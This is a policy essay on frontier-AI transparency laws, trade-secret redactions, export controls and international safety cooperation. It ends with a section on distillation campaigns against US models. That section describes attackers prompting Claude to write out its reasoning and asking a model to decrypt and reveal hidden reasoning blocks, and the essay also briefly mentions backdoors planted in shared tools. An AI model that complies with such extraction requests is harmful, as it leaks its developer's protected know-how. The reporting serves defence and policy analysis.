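Most people who want to know whether a model is safe will read a report on the developer's website, possibly with some passages blacked out, rather than check a cryptographic proof. American developers used to publish these reports voluntarily and decide for themselves what to leave out. California has required them since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The three states' laws use almost identical wording to let developers remove trade secrets.

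### What developers must publish

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its protection of unreleased weights. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

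A developer can redact these documents where this is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets". It can also do so to protect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

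New York's RAISE Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same clause with trivial wording changes. It requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", which California doesn't, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, also repeats the clause. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read these materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

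In the European Union, the regulator sees much more than the public. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where needed to assess or reduce such risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Act itself binds the Commission to confidentiality and requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content.

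| Law | Who sees the full version | Must the developer justify redactions? | Who can contest them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No outsider has an express right to | Yes, in the published document, as far as secrecy allows | The Attorney General, by suing |
| New York RAISE Act | No outsider yet; a state office may consider asking for frameworks | Same as California | The Attorney General, by suing |
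| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor, from 2028 | Same as California | The auditor can report a breach; only the Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office | Not to the public | The Commission, through its general supervision |

None of the three states has a procedure for challenging a redaction. An attorney general would have to sue the developer for failing to publish "a compliant document" and argue that the redaction wasn't necessary. Under the five-year rule, the redacted text should still exist if a court wants to see it. A journalist or rival who suspects a developer of hiding something can complain to the state but can't sue under these laws.

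Employees may be the most likely to challenge redactions, because they know what was removed. In California and Illinois, developers may not stop staff who work on critical safety risks from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection applies even if the danger involves no breach of the law. In that respect it is broader than the federal trade-secret immunity, which covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

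### Leaving things out without redacting them

The redaction clause has limited effect because the states require only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that writes "the model scored below our threshold for cyberattacks" has arguably summarised the result. Because it has redacted nothing, it doesn't have to describe or justify what it left out. The main check on such a sentence is a separate ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

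The clause also doesn't clearly cover secrets that belong to someone else. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 protects "the frontier developer's" trade secrets, while safety work often relies on material from other companies under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator's held-out questions are one example. The developer could argue that it must redact them to comply with trade-secret law, but it is unclear how much redaction that argument would justify. The developer risks breaching the agreement if it redacts too little and being fined if it redacts too much.

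Martinez adds that the clause covers only published documents. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and presumably can't redact those. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Martinez advises writing confidentiality agreements that mention these disclosures specifically instead of relying on a standard exception for legally required disclosures.

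### Hattingh's criticism and the final laws

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh 2025) made two main criticisms of the bills then before legislators in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. The first was that a genuine trade secret could stay hidden however badly the public needed it. For example, a developer might invent an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, leaving readers unable to judge whether it was any good. This criticism also applies to all three enacted state laws, because none of them limits trade-secret redactions on public-interest grounds.

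His second criticism was that nobody would check whether a redacted passage was a trade secret. The definition is so broad that a company can nearly always argue that a passage qualifies, and it has good reason to do so if the passage is embarrassing. The final laws differ from the drafts on this point, mostly for the worse. Hattingh wrote that every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted text. In New York, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the state's homeland security division could ask for it too. The final New York text includes no right to request unredacted text.

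New York's new AI office may consider requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office will review submitted frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University. The review will be of limited use for checking redactions if reviewers receive only the redacted text that the public sees.

Illinois has the best check of the three. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade-secret claims. The final law partly addresses this. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The audit also covers compliance with the section on frameworks and reports, including the redaction clause, so an auditor could report that a redaction wasn't necessary. But the law requires auditors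 to have expertise in AI safety and doesn't mention trade-secret law.

The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. Yet the same law exempts unredacted audit reports held by state officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

Hattingh proposed a remedy for each problem. The first would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret whose disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", though the developer could still redact the passage on other grounds, such as national security. The second would require developers to send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would get a hearing and could propose another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version. Federal rules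 on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

### The case for strong exemptions

Foreign intelligence services can read a public report as easily as voters can. If an official releases a passage in the mistaken belief that the public needs it, no appeal can make it secret again, whereas a mistaken redaction can be corrected later. Developers might also write less down, or test less, if they expected to have to publish their best methods. Hattingh accepts that there are strong reasons to protect AI companies' secrets but objects to giving those reasons priority in every case.

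His public-interest clause might also change less than he hopes. Foreign governments and competitors want much of the same know-how, so a developer that could no longer call a passage a trade secret could often cite national security instead.

In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) oppose carving whole areas of public interest out of trade-secret law. They argue that such carve-outs are likely to be uncertain, too broad, and ineffective. They would rather give third parties a role in transparency and develop public-interest stewardship. Hattingh's clause is narrower because it applies only to certain safety documents, but it would still be uncertain. Two honest lawyers could easily disagree about whether the public needs to know how a developer fine-tuned a model before testing it.

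Hattingh considers the public-interest clause the more important of his two proposals. For anyone worried about foreign theft, the challenge procedure looks better, since an official can read a redacted passage and reject a false secrecy claim without publishing a real secret. It is also closer to what Keller and Aplin want. However, it would put the unredacted text on another set of government computers, which a state would have to secure before requesting the text.

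### Can a state force a company to publish a secret?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose such data. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, because the company then had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the data would stay secret. It had no such expectation for data it submitted after the law changed. The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation, although Hattingh describes it as striking down part of the law.

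In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them where this "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

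Hattingh wants a public-interest limit now because of these cases. A company that develops a testing method in 2027, under a law that lets it redact trade secrets, can later argue that it relied on that law. That argument gets stronger the longer the present clauses stand. A legislature could still change the rules for information that developers create after the change, as Congress did for pesticides, or it could pay compensation.

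### X.AI v. Bonta

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, with no exemption for trade secrets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law on 29 December 2025 and published its own brief summary the next day.

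xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that the trade secrets claim has two versions. The more aggressive version is that the state is appropriating xAI's property. Hattingh knows of no company that has won that argument over a trade secret.

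In the more conventional version, a court weighs the economic damage to the company, the purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy. Hattingh thinks xAI is weak on the last point, because there was no long tradition of keeping summaries of AI training data secret and California already requires many other disclosures, such as the chemicals in cleaning products. But he concedes that disclosing the summaries only to regulators might serve some of the law's purpose. The law also applies retroactively to models released since 2022, and their developers can no longer avoid it by staying out of California.

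Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written about the industry in general and hadn't identified anything distinctive about its own data. For instance, the company never alleged that it used datasets nobody else had or cleaned its data in an unusual way. He was also unconvinced that "dataset" was vague, since xAI used the word throughout its complaint.

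The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and that the state therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard. He wanted more evidence on whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" overall, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

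The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court hadn't ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

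SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets, which makes the laws less vulnerable to trade secret claims. Redaction does not resolve a developer's objection to being compelled to speak at all. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could reach the safety laws in three states. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a more relaxed standard when a law requires disclosure of accurate information about a commercial product.

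A narrow ruling for California might not fully protect the safety laws either. Bernal's reasoning depended on customers using the summaries to choose a product, but a framework for preventing mass casualties is meant mainly for people who may never buy the model. Hattingh thinks the safety laws serve a more pressing public interest, and a court would probably give that weight.

### One paragraph, redacted two ways

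The following paragraph comes from an imaginary safety report on an imaginary Model K. The full version reads:

> Our framework requires stronger safeguards if a model can solve at least half of our 120 hard intrusion tasks. With its refusals removed, Model K solved 37 of them, or 31% (95% confidence interval: 23% to 39%). Before the test we fine-tuned it on 14,000 solutions recorded by our security team. During the test, a second model ranked 64 possible next steps at a time and kept the best. Without these two techniques, Model K solved 19%. We stopped each attempt after four hours. When we repeated 20 of the tasks with a limit of 20 hours, it solved nine instead of six, so we can't rule out that it would reach the threshold with more time. We decided it doesn't need stronger safeguards.

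A rival would like to have the third and fourth sentences, which describe a recipe for making a model better at difficult tasks. An overcautious lawyer might produce this:

> Our framework requires stronger safeguards if a model can ██████████. With its refusals removed, Model K ██████████. ██████████ ██████████ ██████████ We decided that it doesn't need stronger safeguards. *(Redactions protect trade secrets.)*

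The reader learns the decision but nothing that could call it into question. The longer runs are the most important evidence because nine out of 20 is 45%, which is close to the threshold and comes from a small sample. No competitor could build anything with that number. The redaction also looks hard to defend as "necessary", though someone would have to sue the developer to find out.

A better version removes only the recipe:

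> Our framework requires stronger safeguards if a model can solve at least half of our 120 hard intrusion tasks. With its refusals removed, Model K solved 37 of them, or 31% (95% confidence interval: 23% to 39%). *(We removed two sentences here as trade secrets. They describe extra training before the test and a way of choosing between possible steps during it.)* Without these two techniques, Model K solved 19%. We stopped each attempt after four hours. When we repeated 20 of the tasks with a limit of 20 hours, it solved nine instead of six, so we can't rule out that it would reach the threshold with more time. We decided it doesn't need stronger safeguards.

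Readers can now see that the developer tried fairly hard to bring out the model's ability, and they can still disagree with the developer's decision. The developer gives away a little, since rivals learn that some combination of training and selection raised the score by 12 percentage points, which may encourage them to look for it. That seems reasonable, because without the lower score readers couldn't tell whether the techniques had made any difference.

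### Judging a redaction

Someone reading a redacted report, or preparing one, can ask four questions about each redaction:

1. Can a reader still find the threshold, the result and the main reasons for doubting the result?
2. What could a rival or an attacker do with the missing words that they can't do now?
3. Would a smaller redaction, a range or a general description protect the secret just as well?
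4. Has anyone independent of the developer read the missing words and stated publicly whether they affect the conclusion?

The overcautious version fails the first question. The second question is the best guard against redactions that merely avoid embarrassment, because "they could criticise us" isn't a valid answer under trade-secret law. Outsiders often can't answer the second question without seeing the text, so the fourth question matters most when the published explanation is vague. METR's statements about Anthropic's redactions are the closest thing to an answer so far.

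Sometimes the evidence in a passage is itself a trade secret, as the details of Opus 4.6's training were in METR's review. Publishing that evidence would inform competitors as well as the public, however it was worded, so the developer has to rely on a trusted reviewer and claim less in public.

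## Sharing tools with foreign researchers, institutes and rival states

A developer that removes a testing method from its public report may still want to share it with a safety institute in London or a university in Singapore. A confidentiality agreement protects the developer's trade-secret claim, but it doesn't satisfy American export law, which covers know-how as well as goods. Anyone who wilfully breaks that law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

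### Five questions before sending anything abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most software and technical information with civilian uses. The regulations follow American material abroad, so a British institute that forwards an American method to a third country may need permission too. A developer can work through five questions in order:

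1. Is the material already published?
2. Did it come from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish?
3. How do the regulations classify it?
4. Who will receive it, and what will they use it for?
5. Does that combination require a licence?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the inquiry usually ends there. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text as of August 2026, unclassified software or technology is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The regulations don't cover published material, so a developer can post a tool for anyone in the world to download but might need a licence to email an unpublished version to one person abroad. Export law therefore makes full publication easier than careful sharing with a few people, even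 where careful sharing would be safer.

Researchers may send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or people doing fundamental research, provided they intend it to become public if accepted. A developer that wants to keep its method secret can't use this provision.

The exclusion for fundamental research also requires that the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. A sponsor can check a draft for its own secrets without affecting the exclusion, but an evaluator that accepts a general veto over its findings, as METR did in its reviews for Anthropic, might lose it. BIS notes that the exclusion covers a project's results but not controlled material released to the researchers for the work. If a company lends a university an unpublished grader, the university may be free to share its findings but not the grader.

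The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Part 734* has a provision for standards work, listed with patents in § 734.10. The Commerce Department began relaxing the rules for standards meetings in 2020, after American companies worried that they couldn't safely discuss technical details with Huawei present. Engineers should check the provision's conditions before taking an unpublished method to a standards meeting.

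Anything that isn't excluded needs a classification. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code. Everything else subject to the regulations gets the label EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. A developer that can't tell which code applies can ask BIS for help under § 748.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

The fourth question matters even for EAR99 material. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology, and for many of them this includes EAR99 items. In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host an international dialogue on AI safety a year earlier. Another rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS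 Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), so anyone planning a project that runs past that date has reason to check now who owns their partner.

Sharing technology within the country can also count as an export. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese employee on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a licence. An employee with a green card doesn't count as a foreign person for this purpose.

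### Model weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that it covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. It didn't cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the definition.

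Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026, a new rule removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule also removed a provision that extended American control to some weights produced abroad.

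No export control category now specifically covers model weights. The regulations can still apply to unpublished weights, and a developer would need a licence to send them to many parties on the Entity List or for certain military uses. But export law no longer places special restrictions on sending a developer's best weights to a company in a friendly country, so the developer has to rely more on its contracts and its own security.

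The November rule also restricts remote use of advanced chips. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is

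12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company that ran a safety test on eight rented chips would be far below the limit, but a large computing cluster shared with Chinese companies could exceed it.

### Two tools, two answers

Suppose an American nonprofit writes an open test runner similar to Britain's Inspect and puts the code on a public website under the MIT licence. Published code is generally outside the export regulations, so even a company on the Entity List can download it. The nonprofit should first check whether the runner contains its own encryption code, because some published encryption software remains subject to the regulations unless it meets extra criteria. It should also be careful about giving private help. If a foreign user asks how to connect the runner to an unpublished set of hacking tasks, the answer may contain unpublished technology.

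Suppose a developer has found a way to draw out a model's hidden skill at cyberattacks and wants to share it privately with an institute abroad. The method is unpublished, and the fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply because the developer intends to keep it secret, so the developer has to classify it for export. A general technique, such as a better way of choosing between a model's possible next steps, would probably be EAR99. If the method comes with working intrusion tools or instructions for growing a pathogen, parts of it could fall under a controlled category or stricter military export rules.

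If the method is EAR99, the developer could probably send it to Britain's AI Security Institute without a licence, but would need one to send it to most organisations on the Entity List. The developer and the institute should agree in writing on whether the institute may pass the method on, since each onward transfer raises the last three questions again. A lawful transfer can still be a bad idea, because the method's legal classification doesn't measure how much a rival would gain from it.

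### Which safety research rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival state on AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid that a cyber test has to imitate.
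- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The researchers then considered how these risks apply to four areas of work.

| Area | Example | What limits the risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | The claim can be one that both sides already know | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw |
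| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The text records existing knowledge | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Test software; a shared computing cluster | Similar tools are already available | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | A test of hacking ability | Measuring a model doesn't improve it | Techniques for drawing out ability also improve products |

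They judged verification and protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations. Their case for verification depends on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering something new. A verification method confirms or refutes a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset, whereas an evaluator who asks what the model was trained on is looking for new information, which could be a secret. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they agreed on beforehand, so each country knows roughly how much the others can see.

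Protocols seem safe because people can write down what they all already know without telling one another anything new, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models.

Evaluations are harder to share safely because they rely on elicitation, the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a prompting trick, greatly improved performance on many tasks, and later became part of the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability by showing whether they are making progress.

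### Why the ratings are open to dispute

Each area is too broad for a single rating. "Infrastructure" includes both a published test runner and a cluster of thousands of chips. Bucknall and colleagues say that Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot probably don't expose sensitive national information. Once a test runner is public, using it with a rival adds almost no risk, whereas a rival could use a shared cluster to train a model as a weapon. Evaluations vary just as much. Two countries could safely work together on questions about false claims in Mandarin and English, but a joint test of a model's hacking skills might reveal what each side's experts know.

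The case for verification may also be too optimistic. Engineers from both sides would need to discuss how AI chips fail in order to design a tamper-proof check on them. The attacks on secure enclaves exploited similar flaws, and a state that learned of a new flaw in a joint project could keep it for its own use. A backdoor in a verification tool would do more damage than one in an ordinary benchmark, because it could let a country break an agreement while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open, with rewards for people who report flaws. That should help, though an intelligence service may value a flaw far more than any reward.

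The more useful a protocol is, the riskier it tends to be to share. Rivals can easily agree that developers should "test for dangerous capabilities", but that agreement changes little. A protocol that specified how hard to test, and with which techniques, would be much more useful, but it would also involve sharing some of the know-how that makes evaluations sensitive.

They argue that shared infrastructure is unlikely to give a rival a large secret advantage, because other partners could notice what the rival was doing on it. This is plausible for a jointly run cluster, but a rival could easily copy shared software and use it at home, where the other partners couldn't watch.

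Finally, they assessed risks and left the benefits for later research. A real decision requires an estimate of both, because a country might reasonably accept more risk for a test that could prevent a pandemic than for a common glossary.

### What national institutes share with one another

Allied governments face a milder version of the same problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting useful information into three tiers, based on whether it includes a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

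| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; testing and risk standards; test software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research; forecasts; detailed test methods; results from a model already on release |
| "High trust": withhold from the wider network, perhaps share with close allies | Results from a model before its release; access to that model; weights and training secrets; reports of break-ins at developers |

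The same information can belong in different tiers at different times. A test result is highly sensitive the week before a model's release, when a competitor could use it, and less sensitive afterwards. Thurnherr also worries that developers would stop cooperating with an institute that shared too freely, since much of its access was voluntary.

Test software is in the safest tier here, although Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure one of the riskier areas. Thurnherr co-wrote that study too, so the difference probably arises because test software is a narrower category than infrastructure. Where detailed test methods belong is less clear. If a method draws more ability out of a model than public techniques do, the answer to the second question is yes, and under Thurnherr's rule an institute should withhold the method from the wider network. A description of what the method measures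 could stay in the grey area.

There are also reasons not to share everything that seems safe. If every institute used the same questions and software, they would all make the same mistakes. Doing some of the same work separately helps them find errors.

The institutes' network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China wasn't a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

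For their first joint test, in 2024, members used Inspect and Moonshot to examine Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and its performance in several languages. A second exercise covered ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Members had to share questions, settings and scores to compare results, but nobody had to reveal a secret model in the first test.

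The US and UK institutes went further than the wider network, which worked with a public model. The two close allies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published a report in December 2024. Unreleased models are in Thurnherr's top tier, so in these early tests the institutes largely did what the framework recommends.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that even a 12-year-old who had the concept could quickly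 understand the mechanics.

Later locks were part of the warhead's design, so American scientists couldn't easily explain them without revealing more of that design. Chinese scientists asked for help with an older type in the early 1990s, and the United States refused. The older locks would have revealed little, so the refusal may have been partly due to fear of appearing to help Chinese espionage.

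American scientists managed to help Russia with more complex systems between 1994 and 2005. They had worked with their Russian counterparts for years and knew them well. When the Russians described an approach that wouldn't work, the Americans could tell them so without revealing what they had built themselves. An experienced AI evaluator could help a foreign institute in the same way, by reviewing its test plan and pointing out approaches that won't work. This still reveals some information, because someone who is told about enough wrong approaches can work out the right one.

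An AI safeguard filter resembles the early locks, because a developer can explain the idea without describing the model. Safety training is more like the later locks, because a full explanation would include how the developer trains its models.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

From 1994 to 1998, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists visited each other's institutions to discuss arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The programme had funding for the equivalent of about 2.2 full-time staff. In March 1997 Sandia National Laboratories ran a two-week workshop in Beijing on the physical protection of storage sites. The two sides also wrote a glossary of technical terms and built a demonstration facility at a Beijing institute. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system. China provided the building, fencing and equipment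 for detecting nuclear material.

Both governments took precautions. Officials approved the topics in advance, and the Americans checked the visitors' backgrounds, limited where they could go, and coached their own staff on handling sensitive questions. China turned down a proposed experiment on detecting underground tests because its scientists feared that the Americans could combine the results with old earthquake records to work out the size of past Chinese explosions. In a joint AI evaluation, a new measurement that is harmless on its own might likewise reveal a secret when someone combines it with data they already have.

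The exchanges ended after a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, alleged in 1999 that China had used them and other contacts to steal nuclear secrets. Scholars later found that the evidence didn't support many of the committee's claims, but by then politicians in both countries had turned against the programme. The exchanges had probably leaked little and had made Chinese storage methods somewhat safer, but China still lacked many parts of a modern monitoring system.

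The precautions seem to have protected the secrets but not the programme. An AI institute that works with a rival should expect similar accusations, and should keep a dated record of every item it shared, who approved it and what it withheld. The record might not persuade a hostile politician, but without it the institute would have little to show anyone who wanted to check.

### The United States and China in late 2026

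American and Chinese researchers have cooperated much more than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not require either country to show the other a model or a test.

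In late 2026 the two governments are negotiating over trade under a truce they extended in September. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, the same day as the suspension of the Entity List rule on affiliates. A trade truce doesn't commit either side to sharing safety research, and the November chip rule makes a large joint computing project harder. Any Chinese developer that Washington adds to the Entity List over distillation would become much harder to work with.

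American researchers can still do a good deal with Chinese colleagues without an export licence if they keep to published material. They could run the same public tests on open models in English and Chinese and compare the scores, or write a shared glossary, as nuclear scientists did. Neither project would show whether a secret Chinese or American model is safe, but the researchers would get to know one another before they had to discuss anything more sensitive.

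## Detecting theft through a model's answers and calling on the government

A foreign company can acquire an American developer's know-how by distilling the developer's model, which means opening accounts, asking millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires neither a joint research project nor a stolen file. In 2026 American companies and the US government accused several leading Chinese developers of distilling American models covertly and on a huge scale.

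### How answers carry know-how

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers do it, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). A company that distils a rival's model gets the results of expensive training without ever seeing the model's weights, training data or architecture.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially valuable, because it shows how to get from the question to the solution. A rival can also use the model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which would give DeepSeek a training signal for its own models.

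Whether any of this is illegal depends on how the rival does it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but a company would ordinarily have to enforce such terms by suing for breach of contract. A trade-secret claim is hard to make for answers that a developer sells to any customer. The developer has a stronger claim for model reasoning that it encrypts and never shows to customers.

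Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the federal law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the operators used false credentials to get around restrictions. Paying with a stolen credit card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. In July the Trump administration's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar distinction, defending "legitimate" distillation and condemning the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

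Critics call this hypocritical, because American developers trained their own models on material they had scraped from the internet. This criticism fairly answers the claim that learning from another company's output is always theft, but it does little to justify using fake identities and stolen cards.

### The 2026 disclosures

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of the House China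 committee the same month that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers and now accused seven Chinese developers. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba allegedly added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days.

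Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A company can therefore obtain a model's answers without ever opening an account with its developer.

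OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract reasoning the company had deliberately hidden. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators took a block from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out. They didn't break the encryption, because OpenAI's own system could already read the block. OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July but said they hadn't necessarily succeeded.

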